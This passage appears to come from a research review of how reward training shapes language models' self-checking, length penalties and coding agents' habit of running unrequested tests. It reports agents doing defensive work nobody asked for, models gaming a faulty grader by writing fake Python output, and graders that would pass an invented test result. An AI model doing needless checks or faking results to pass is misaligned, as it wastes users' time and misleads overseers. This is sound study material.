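
In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) used this argument to explain why a model can improve by training on the majority vote among its own answers, even though the vote is often wrong. Using one set of responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared the update from correct grades with the updates from faulty grades. In the table, 1 means that the two updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

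| Share of grades flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 reflect sampling error. Flipping a fraction ε of the grades at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so with 30 percent flipped, the update keeps its direction at 40 percent of its strength. The shared rule failed the longest correct responses and passed the shortest incorrect ones. Wilson and colleagues did not study checking, but checking usually makes a response longer, so a grader with this bias would consistently discourage it across prompts.

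Their result concerns single updates, but small differences can accumulate over a training run. Training a larger model on majority votes for 20 steps raised the accuracy of its own majority vote on a mathematics test from 74.7 to 77.2 percent. Training on correct answers raised it to 84.5 percent.

Models can also learn to trigger a grader's errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy improved and then stalled. When it was "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero because the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, as if they had run a program. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

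Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveyed 58 studies and reached a similar conclusion: random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. The survey found audits of the graders for long agent tasks but no training studies, so it is uncertain how well the conclusion applies to coding agents. The audits are not reassuring; in one, an attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from a widely used coding benchmark.

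Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for these nine. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6 votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time.

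### Cues that a hazard is present

So far the agent has had to check either always or never. If a cue in the task suggests a hazard, the agent can check when the cue appears and skip the check otherwise. This conditional checking is the counterpart of what biologists call plasticity, in which an organism adjusts its form or behavior to a cue.

Suppose a warning appears on 80 percent of hazard tasks and 10 percent of safe ones. With the original catch rate, loss and premium, the average scores are:

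| Hazard rate | Never check | Always check | Check after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.923 |

At a hazard rate of 5 percent, a warning raises the chance of a hazard to 30 percent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 1.2 percent. The threshold for checking is 2.5 percent, so the agent should check only after a warning. At a hazard rate of 20 percent, the chance of a hazard without a warning is still 5.3 percent, so the agent should always check and the warning is useless. A perfectly reliable warning would still help at that rate, raising the average score to 0.956.

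Ecologists value cues differently, by how much they raise long-run growth. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, consider an organism that can take two forms. The wet-year form leaves 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the dry-year form leaves 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year. If the two kinds of year are equally common, a lineage without a cue grows fastest by producing 62.5 percent wet-year forms, and it multiplies by about 2.47 a year. A cue that perfectly predicted the year would raise this by 56 percent, to 3.87. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the gain in log growth rate can never exceed the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty. The limit here is one bit, equivalent to doubling the growth factor.

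Ordinary reward training has no such limit. The forecast's value there is the rise in average payoff, from 3 to 4 in this example, so multiplying every payoff by ten would also multiply that value by ten.

Lineage growth and expected reward also favor different responses to partly reliable cues. Joschinski and Bonte, in *Transgenerational plasticity and bet-hedging*, describe aphids that use the length of the night to predict winter. In their simplified example, an ordinary offspring leaves 4 descendants if the weather stays mild and 0.1 if winter arrives, while an overwintering offspring leaves 1 in either case. The lineage grows fastest with 61 percent overwintering offspring if the chance of winter is 50 percent, and with 90 percent if the chance is 70 percent. The best mixture therefore shifts gradually as the nights lengthen. If these numbers of descendants were rewards, expected reward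 would favor only ordinary offspring until the chance of winter passed 77 percent, and only overwintering offspring after that.

Detecting a cue that a safeguard is needed can itself use resources. In models of microbes, the machinery for sensing a change slows growth all the time, so microbes that switch forms at random do better than those that sense changes if conditions change rarely enough. Similarly, an agent that reasons at length about whether to check uses tokens for that reasoning on every task.

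Ding and colleagues tested whether language models use cues to decide when to check, if checking reduces their reward. In one task, an eight-billion-parameter model answered obscure factual questions and could first look up a passage, which reduced the reward for a correct answer by an amount that varied between questions. The average reward was 0.226 when the model never looked anything up, 0.213 when it always did, and 0.283 when it decided for itself. The average rose to 0.293 when the prompt also gave the model a calibrated estimate of its chance of answering correctly unaided.

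In the other task, the model had to read a data file whose name hinted at its format. It could test its guesses about the format or run its code straight away, and both reduced the final reward. Training with GRPO raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always tested before running any code, regardless of the relative size of the two penalties. The untrained model had done the same, so training probably had almost no untested attempts to reinforce. Ding and colleagues then used a small separate model to convert each file name into explicit probabilities, which they added to the prompt. With these probabilities, the trained model adjusted its testing to the penalties and earned 0.268. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a cue in the training data does not guarantee that a model will learn when to check.

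### The model's own slips

An agent's own random actions can also create a hazard. A standard textbook example is cliff walking, in which a simulated agent crosses a grid from one end of a cliff to the other. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge. During training, the agent takes a random step 10 percent of the time to explore.

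The classic algorithm Q-learning estimates the value of each step as if the agent will act perfectly afterward, so it learns the path along the edge, where random steps sometimes send the agent over. Sarsa, another classic algorithm, bases its estimates on what the agent actually does next, including the random steps, so it learns a longer path farther from the edge. Sarsa earns more reward during training, although Q-learning finds the path that would be best without random steps.

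The break-even rule explains why. In the usual layout, the edge path passes ten squares where a random downward step is fatal. If the agent moves in a random one of four directions 10 percent of the time, it has about a 22 percent chance of falling per crossing, for an expected loss of at least 22 points. Moving one row away from the edge adds only two steps, which lose two points. If the agent moved at random only 0.5 percent of the time, the expected loss from falling would be a little over 1 point, and the detour would no longer be worthwhile. If exploration gradually stops, Sarsa also ends up taking the edge path.

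Haaland and colleagues describe a biological version, the cliff-edge effect, using their lopsided fitness curve. The more individuals of one genotype vary by chance, the farther the genotype's best average trait value is from the steep side of the curve. The best average was 0.044 units from the peak when the trait's standard deviation was half the curve's width parameter, and 0.458 units from it when the standard deviation was twice the width parameter.

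Language models slip similarly because they usually draw each token at random from a range of likely ones. GRPO and PPO score the resulting rollouts, including the slips, so they resemble Sarsa in this respect. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps on a task and has a 0.1 percent chance of a ruinous slip at each step. About 3.9 percent of its tasks will contain a slip, which is enough to make the check in the running example worthwhile. If less random sampling halves the chance of a slip at each step, only about 2.0 percent of tasks will contain one, and the check is no longer worthwhile.

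Safeguards against a model's own random mistakes should therefore lose value as sampling becomes less random, either because the developer lowers the temperature (the setting that controls the randomness) or because training concentrates probability on fewer options. Missing files and ambiguous instructions are equally common at any temperature, so safeguards against such hazards should keep their value. Checks for mistakes that the model makes consistently should also keep their value, provided the check does not repeat the mistake. The next section describes an experiment on reflection that varied the temperature.

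### When hazards are more common in use

Training can only respond to how often hazards occur in its own tasks. A developer who removes broken or ambiguous tasks so that the grader can score the rest reliably also removes hazards that the model will later meet in users' requests. Leaving out unanswerable questions likewise removes cases where the model should decline to guess (see the section on caution).

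In ecology, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give a formula for the cost of preparing for the wrong conditions. Suppose that only offspring suited to the year survive. If bad years occur with probability p but a lineage prepares a fraction x of its offspring for them, its log growth rate falls below the best possible by

p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

If a fifth of years are bad and a lineage prepares 5 percent of its offspring for them, it grows about 13 percent less each generation than it could. A lineage that prepares none dies out in the first bad year.

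For a model that always or never checks, a difference between the hazard's rate in training and its rate in use matters only if the two rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If 4 percent of training tasks and 20 percent of tasks in use carry the hazard, the model learns to check, which is still the better policy in use. But if the rates are 1 and 5 percent, it learns not to check and scores 0.95 in use, where constant checking would have scored 0.97. Needless checking never loses more than the premium and any false alarms, while a missing check loses more as hazards become more common or more serious. Developers who don't know how common a hazard will be in use therefore have a reason to err toward making it too common in training.

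Conditional checking holds up better when the hazard rate changes. In the earlier table, an agent trained at a hazard rate of 1 percent does best by checking only after a warning. If the rate in deployment is 20 percent, this policy scores 0.923, close to the 0.940 for constant checking and far above the 0.800 for never checking. But the warning has to work in deployment as it did in training. If something like an unusual file name marked the hazard tasks in training, the agent could learn to rely on that and score little better in deployment than one that never checks.

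## Checking: when models learn to verify their own reasoning

The break-even rule treats a check's catch rate and false-alarm rate as fixed. But when a language model checks its own reasoning, the same network does the work and checks it, so training can change how often the model checks, how well it checks and how often its work needs checking. For example, a model may check more often while its checks get worse.

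### A controlled test with small models

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured all three in models with only 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. The models used no natural language and learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles one step at a time. To multiply 123 by 45, for example, a model can rewrite the problem as 123 × 40 + 615 and then as 123 × 0 + 5,535. It can mark each step right or wrong, and if it marks a step wrong, it discards that step and tries again from the same point.

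Yu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate worked examples, then to predict the correct marks for their own steps. Finally, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no separate reward for checking.

How much such a check helps depends on two error rates. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct, e₋ the share of correct steps that the check rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. The chance that an accepted step is correct is then

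μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

This is higher than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is below 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited attempts, checking raises accuracy on whole problems if and only if the same condition holds. Marking steps at random makes the two error rates add up to exactly 1, so any check better than chance helps. The proof assumes that one accepted mistake makes the final answer wrong and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

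Real training limits the number of attempts, and this changes the result. Suppose a problem needs ten correct steps and μ is 0.8:

| Check | Correct, unlimited attempts | Average attempts used | Correct within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10 | 10.7% |
| e₋ = 0.1, e₊ = 0.1 | 76% | 13.5 | 63% |
| e₋ = 0.4, e₊ = 0.1 | 66% | 20 | 10.0% |
| e₋ = 0.4, e₊ = 0.6 | 10.7% | 16.7 | 4.3% |

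With unlimited attempts, the check in the third row would raise accuracy sixfold. With a limit of 15 attempts, it is slightly worse than no check, because the model uses up attempts redoing steps that were already right.

Yu and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison. They took a four-million-parameter multiplication model that could choose whether to check each step, and replaced its verdicts with correct ones, to which they added errors at a set rate. In both versions, the check accepted 10 percent of wrong steps. When it also rejected 10 percent of correct steps, the model was checking 59.8 percent of its steps after 25 passes of training. When it rejected 40 percent, checking fell to zero, even though the error rates add up to only 0.5 and the theorem therefore favors checking.

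A similar problem arose without artificial errors. After imitation training, the smallest model rejected 38 percent of correct steps on hard multiplications and accepted 4 percent of wrong ones. Turning on its checks lowered its accuracy from 52.7 to 44.6 percent.

### More checking, but not better checking

Yu and colleagues tested whether ordinary rewards encourage checking. They gave the models equal numbers of examples with and without checks, then trained them with GRPO at two sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1.25, which makes sampling more random than usual, the four-million-parameter model learned to check often, especially when multiplying long numbers. It still checked rarely when trained at a temperature of 1. Even at the higher temperature, training did little to encourage checking in the smallest model, which seldom found the right answer by trying again.

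This fits the prediction that safeguards against a model's own slips become more valuable as sampling becomes more random, but other explanations are possible. Yu and colleagues emphasize exploration, because rejecting a step is useful only if the next attempt is different, and more random sampling makes that more likely. The higher temperature probably also made the model try checking more often early in training, when skipping the check was the more common choice. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

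Training did not reliably make the checks more accurate. The four-million-parameter model, in a version that had to mark every step, changed as follows on hard multiplications:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps rejected | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong steps accepted | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Accuracy with checks off | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy with checks on | 62.2% | 77.0% |

The model became much more lenient. The rates at which it rejected correct steps and accepted wrong ones added up to 26 percent before training and 57 percent afterward, so it became worse at telling the two apart. Accuracy rose mainly because the steps improved, and the benefit of checking shrank from 5.3 points to 3.4. Across all the models, the share of correct steps rejected fell by more than five points in 25 cases, and in 20 of these the share of wrong steps accepted rose.

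Leniency makes sense under this reward because rejecting a correct step always uses up an attempt, while accepting wrong steps matters less as they become rarer. Leniency is also easy to learn, since a small change to the model's output layer can make every step more likely to pass. But a check that has become lenient on familiar problems gives little protection on unfamiliar ones. On numbers longer than any in training, the same model accepted 7.5 percent of wrong steps before GRPO and about two-thirds after it.

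Yu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The difference in the controlled comparison, where checking was at 60 percent in one case and zero in the other, is less likely to be noise.

Even before reward training begins, language models also differ in how much they check their work. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models that already tended to verify their work and backtrack from dead ends improved more under reinforcement learning. Models that lacked these habits could also make large gains after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of them.

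The experiments show that a model's starting habits strongly affect how much it improves. They don't establish that training amplifies only the habits a model already has, though people sometimes summarize the result that way. That stronger claim is a reasonable expectation, because rewards act on what the model samples. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the task to determine which habits training amplifies and which it suppresses. In Countdown, where checking a sum is easy and wrong guesses are common, verification and backtracking mattered most, but other tasks may reward different habits.

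### Are confirming checks wasted?

Large reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going, rechecking the result or solving the problem another way. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this behavior in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each model on five mathematics tests and used another language model to find every point where a rollout stated a candidate answer. They called the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection.

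More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged. Those that turned a wrong answer into a right one mostly made up less than 2 percent of the total. This sounds like a poor return, but a rollout can contain many reflections, and the 2 percent figure doesn't reveal how many errors they removed. Comparing the first answer with the final one is more informative. These are averages over the five tests for four of the models:

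| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Extra tokens after first answer | Points gained per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 43% | 0.5 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 68% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 42% | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 27% | 3.1 |

Reflections removed between 14 and 19 percent of these models' errors. When the reward depends only on the final answer and the model has tokens to spare, reflections act as insurance. Most of them change nothing, just as most insured ships arrive safely, but they still raise the average score. If there is a penalty for using tokens, whether reflections are worthwhile depends on the model. At 2 points per 1,000 tokens, they would be worthwhile for gpt-oss-20b but not for the other three models.

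Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. They regard this as a mismatch, but it seems reasonable given that reflection corrected a much larger share of errors on easy problems in their own tests. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2 percent at the first answer to 97.4 percent at the last, so reflection removed two-thirds of its errors. On the much harder 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose only from 81.7 to 82.1 percent, removing about 2 percent of the errors. Under the break-even rule, hard problems have a higher hazard rate but a far lower catch rate. A model can often find a slip it made on an easy problem, but if it misunderstands a hard problem, it will probably misunderstand it again when checking.

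Some of these apparent corrections may be extraction errors, since human raters accepted only 94 percent of the extracted answers. The study also counts only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model checks an intermediate step and fixes it before then, the fix improves the first answer but isn't counted as a correction, so checking as a whole may help more than the table suggests.

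Kang and colleagues then tested the effect of removing most of the reflections. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found an answer, which saved 29.9 percent of tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. A second version first predicted from the question whether reflection was likely to correct an error, and if so let the model continue to its third answer. It saved 24.5 percent of tokens and reached 81.8 percent accuracy. This is a form of conditional checking, but the cue was weak, and the method recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy.

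Training had much the same effect as in Yu and colleagues' small models. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. The result was similar when two other models learned to imitate solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth answer, with the same total number of training tokens. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 points on average, nearly all of it from better first answers. Including more examples of successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

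Reflections in the training data may therefore be useful even if the model's own reflections rarely are. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reflections in the data show the model several ways of solving the same problem.

### Length penalties as a premium

Long reasoning is expensive to run, and Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey dozens of methods for shortening it. A common one is to deduct for length during training. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the standard reward:

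reward = 1 − γ × (number of tokens) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The factor γ sets the premium for checking. If γ is 0.00005, a 400-token check lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.02. Suppose the model is correct 95 percent of the time with the check. If a solution takes 1,000 tokens before the check, the check has to raise the pass rate by more than 2 percentage points to increase the expected reward. If the solution takes 8,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer is only 0.6 before the check, so the check has to raise the pass rate by more than about 3.2 points.

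Keeping γ small may not preserve checking under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the length penalty in groups where every rollout is correct.

Peng and colleagues argue that a flat penalty, with the same γ for every problem, discourages long reasoning where hard problems need it and does too little about padding on easy ones. Their alternative compares each correct answer's length only with other correct answers to the same problem, and multiplies the penalty by the group's pass rate. A problem that the model rarely solves therefore carries almost no length penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and the 2025 AIME, among others:

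| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Flat penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty scaled by pass rate | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The scaled penalty cut tokens without losing accuracy. But the flat penalty hurt accuracy most on the easy test, and the same happened with a second model, so too much pressure on hard problems cannot be the whole explanation. GRPO's magnification of small differences could be part of the explanation, since only the flat-penalty run used GRPO. However, the training set contained no grade-school problems, so the effect would have had to carry over from easier competition problems.

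In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the length penalty used to train a 15-billion-parameter model. The flat penalty applied only to rollouts close to the length limit. The scaled version multiplied the penalty on correct rollouts by the problem's pass rate. On the 2025 AIME, the model averaged 73.3 percent before training, 71.7 percent with the flat penalty and 78.3 percent with the scaled one, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain because the AIME has only 30 problems. The model used only 2 percent more tokens with the scaled penalty than with the flat one. On a coding test, it scored 67.7 percent with the flat penalty and 70.8 percent with the scaled one.

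We can't tell from these figures whether the models checked less, because a model can also save tokens by writing more tersely. Pardinas and colleagues found that their trained model took about as many reasoning steps as before but used roughly 35 percent fewer tokens per step on correct answers. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classified the reasoning itself and reported that backtracking declined during training with length-based rewards, while verification's share stayed stable. A stable share of a shorter response can still mean fewer checks in total, but if the penalty removed checks first, we would expect their share to fall.

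Other researchers have been less confident that checks will survive. *REA-RL* (2025) warns that a length reward can favor "short yet non-reflective responses" and adds a reward for words such as "wait" and "check." To avoid encouraging endless reflection, it penalizes only responses in which such words are rarer than in 80 percent of the training data. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) instead penalizes similar words, by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity. Because both methods measure vocabulary, a model could satisfy the first by writing "wait" without checking anything, and could avoid the second's penalty by checking without using those words.

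### Training the checker itself

A model's skill at judging its own work also depends on which tasks it trains on. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on five kinds of task, then asked each copy to judge its own solutions in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. Each copy judged once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning. The average scores were:

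| Training tasks | Judging the final answer | Judging the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use over several turns | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Every kind of training improved judgments of final answers, but only training on tool use improved judgments of intermediate steps. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that this is because an agent that uses tools has to read the result of each call and decide whether its plan still works, so judging intermediate steps helps it earn reward. In mathematics, the model sees no such results and receives a score only at the end. The paper does not test this explanation separately.

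The declines from single-task training were uneven. Training on mathematics slightly improved step-by-step judgments in mathematics, from 91.8 to 93.8, but lowered them in science from 73.4 to 56.2. Mixed training lowered judgment scores by far the most, even though the resulting model solved problems about as well as one made by combining the five specialists. A developer who looked only at problem-solving scores would have missed this loss. The comparison is imperfect because each model judged its own solutions. The mix of right and wrong work therefore differed between models, and some sets may have been easier to judge.

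Developers can also reward verification directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct, with no reward for solving anything. At each step the procedure was:

1. The model attempts a set of mathematics problems, and a program grades the attempts.
2. The trainer discards malformed attempts and problems that the model never solves.
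3. The trainer selects equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
4. The model judges each one and earns a reward if its judgment is right.

Half the solutions are wrong, so a model that accepts everything earns only half the available reward. This removes the incentive for leniency that Yu and colleagues observed. The even split also effectively sets the hazard rate at 50 percent, far above the rate a capable model would encounter in its own work.

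Learning to judge made the models about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did, and with much shorter solutions. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests, with average tokens in parentheses, was:

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
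| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably improve their ability to judge solutions. When they judged another model's solutions, this training changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training them to judge solutions raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the solutions are shorter because a model with better judgment checks when something looks wrong and skips needless checks. To test part of this, they inserted mistakes into partial solutions and asked two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model to continue them. The version trained to judge recovered considerably more often than the version trained to solve. Yu and colleagues saw a related effect at a much smaller scale. Learning to mark steps right or wrong raised their smallest model's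 accuracy on hard multiplications from 2.0 to 52.7 percent even with its checks turned off, although their largest model did not improve.

When training rewards judgment directly, the model earns the reward even if checking would not have helped enough in ordinary work to justify the effort. This method takes extra computation, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on mathematics with fairly small models. If ordinary reward training follows, checking again has to help enough to justify the effort. Their alternating schedule avoids relying on that by returning to judgment throughout training.

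## Redundancy: repeated tests and defensive code

Coding agents often rerun tests that have already passed. Luo and colleagues measured how much time this extra testing takes. They call defensive work beyond what a task requires "over-defense", and they also asked why rewarding agents for finishing tasks doesn't get rid of it.

### Choices that earn the same score

Luo and colleagues built small tasks from open-source software projects and set aside 48 of them, from four projects, to evaluate the agent. In 35 of these, the agent runs tests and reports the result. In the other 13, it adds an entry to a list in the code. Each task has one version that states how much checking to do, such as one run of a named test, and another that leaves the amount open, such as "See whether the tests pass now and tell me the result." The open version of the 13 editing tasks doesn't mention testing.

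A program called the behavioral checker replays the agent's commands. It tracks whether the agent made the requested edit and ran the requested tests, and it flags any further defensive work. If the instruction states an amount, rerunning a test that has already passed counts as over-defense. If the instruction leaves the amount open, the agent may run tests two to four times, depending on the task, but the checker flags any run of the project's full test suite. People who labeled a sample of runs without seeing the checker's verdicts mostly agreed with it.

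The share of runs with over-defense was:

| Model | Amount stated | Amount open | Amount open, full suite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (4 billion parameters) | 6.8% | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 54.7% |

Some of this "over-defense" may be a fair reading of the request. In 26 of the 48 tasks, or 54 percent, the open version asks whether "the tests" pass without naming any, and running every test is a natural way to find out. Full-suite runs make up close to that share for all five models, which suggests they come mostly from those tasks. Without them, the rates are between 14 and 43 percent.

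A separate grader checks only the final state of the files. In the small model's training runs, 97.8 percent of over-defensive runs passed, compared with 96.5 percent of the others, so the extra work made almost no difference to the score.

Luo and colleagues trace the habit to "silent forks", turns where every action the agent could take next has the same chance of passing, but only some are over-defensive. For example, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit, run the test again or run the full suite. None of these changes the files, so the grade is the same. The researchers examined 317 points where a successful run by the small model first became over-defensive. At 316 of them, neither the action it took nor the better alternative changed the project.

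They then prove that outcome rewards provide no training signal at a silent fork. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let c be the chance of passing, which is the same for every action. The fork's contribution to the expected update is

Σₐ c · ∇π(a) = c · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = c · ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. Every action has the same value, c, so the gains and losses cancel. Methods that credit each turn for changing the chance of success do no better, because no action at the fork changes that chance.

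The proof applies only when the outcomes are exactly equal. It doesn't cover the first test after a risky edit, which may reveal a fault, or repeated testing that uses up the time limit.

It does cover some tests that the user asked for. When the task is only to run a test and report the result, the grader only confirms that the files are unchanged. An agent that skipped the test and invented a result would pass, so outcome reward gives it no reason to run even that test. But when Luo and colleagues put the four leading models at 190 points where a requested test was still due, none of them submitted early. They must have learned to run it from something other than this kind of grade.

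### A penalty that failed

To reduce over-defense, Luo and colleagues put the checker into the reward. They trained the small model with GRPO for 12 rounds, giving a reward of 1 only if a run passed and contained no over-defense. On tasks with an open amount, the over-defense rate went from 59.4 to 64.6 percent, a change well within the noise.

The trouble is that a run has to avoid over-defense at every fork to earn anything. If a run passes m silent forks and the model acts proportionately at each with probability p, the chance of a clean run is ρ = p^m. A group of G rollouts teaches the model something only if it contains both clean and flagged runs, which happens with probability

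1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G

With groups of six and p at 70 percent, the chance that a group contains both clean and unclean runs is 88 percent for one fork, 67 percent for five and 16 percent for ten. In the experiment, every rollout earned the same reward in 71 percent of the groups with an open amount, and most of those groups contained no clean run.

A single proportionate step is much easier to find. When the researchers went back to the 317 forks and sampled 12 new actions at each, at least one was acceptable in 264 cases. Their method, ForkDPO, uses these samples to build pairs of actions from the same point in a run. The preferred action is to submit if the requested checks are complete and otherwise to run the missing check once. The rejected action is the over-defensive one that the model took. The training loss for a pair is

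ln(1 + e^(h⁻ − h⁺)), where h = 0.1 × ln(π/π₀)

Here π₀ is the probability of the action before training, h⁺ is for the preferred action, and h⁻ is for the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both actions lead to the same grade.

ForkDPO lowered the over-defense rate from 70.3 to 58.9 percent and the median time per run from 143 to 90 seconds. The same procedure with pairs at random turns lowered the over-defense rate only to 67.7 percent. The rate of full-suite runs hardly changed, at 52.6 percent, even though a full-suite run was the rejected response in 136 of the 317 over-defense pairs. We would expect this if the model runs the full suite because the instruction asks about "the tests" without naming any.

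The size of the improvement is uncertain. Luo and colleagues' GRPO run started at 59.4 percent, about where ForkDPO finished, though they measured that starting point on half as many test runs. If GRPO and ForkDPO started from the same untrained model, as they appear to have, measurements of that model can differ by as much as ForkDPO's whole effect. The comparison with random turns is better evidence that placement matters, because both methods have the same baseline and the same number of test runs.

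Penalizing only excess can lead a model to skip tests it was asked to run. In an earlier, smaller experiment, the model trained on over-defense pairs alone skipped the requested test in up to 11.9 percent of runs on one set of tasks. Adding pairs in which running a requested test was preferred to submitting early eliminated the skipping.

### Where the habit comes from

If outcome reward has no effect at silent forks, it neither builds nor removes a safeguard that never changes the score. The safeguard is then like a neutral trait in biology, which doesn't affect reproduction and becomes more or less common by chance. In a language model, though, the same parameters also control behavior at other turns, so learning something useful there can also strengthen a useless habit.

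This account is an interpretation, because Luo and colleagues did not train any model on outcome reward alone. It also explains only why over-defense persists. There are several possible explanations for how it started:

- **Imitation and preferences.** The examples that a model imitates may include repeated tests, and raters may find a report of thorough testing reassuring.
- **Habits from harder tasks.** Extra tests do catch faults in large, risky edits. A model that learned to test there may keep doing so where it is pointless.
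- **Growth of whatever is common.** If submitting and retesting earn the same reward but a third action, such as a careless edit, earns less, the turn is no longer a silent fork. The plain policy gradient's preference for the more common of two tied behaviors then applies, so an agent that already tends to retest would do so increasingly often.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, provides some evidence that agents carry over habits from harder tasks. It contains 200 pairs of coding tasks that differ by one fact. In one pair, the agent replaces some old code with a function that requires Python 3.10. In the first version, the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, so a fallback for older versions is pointless. The second version adds a note that another tool, still on Python 3.8, uses copies of the same files.

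Over 9,600 runs with eight models, the rates of the defensive behavior in question were:

| Fact that makes the safeguard unnecessary | Rate without the fact | Rate with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone else already guards against it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has set a limit on checking | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

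Overall, the fact halved the rate, from 48.4 to 24.2 percent. Pure drift would not explain this, because there is no particular reason a habit that spread by chance would become less frequent when there is evidence that it is unnecessary. The models seem to have learned to check conditionally but to use cues poorly. They respond well to limits in the instruction but hardly at all to facts like an automatic system already testing every change. The benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of the kind of fact from that of its location, since facts about limits and accepted risks are in the instruction and the others are mostly in the project's files.

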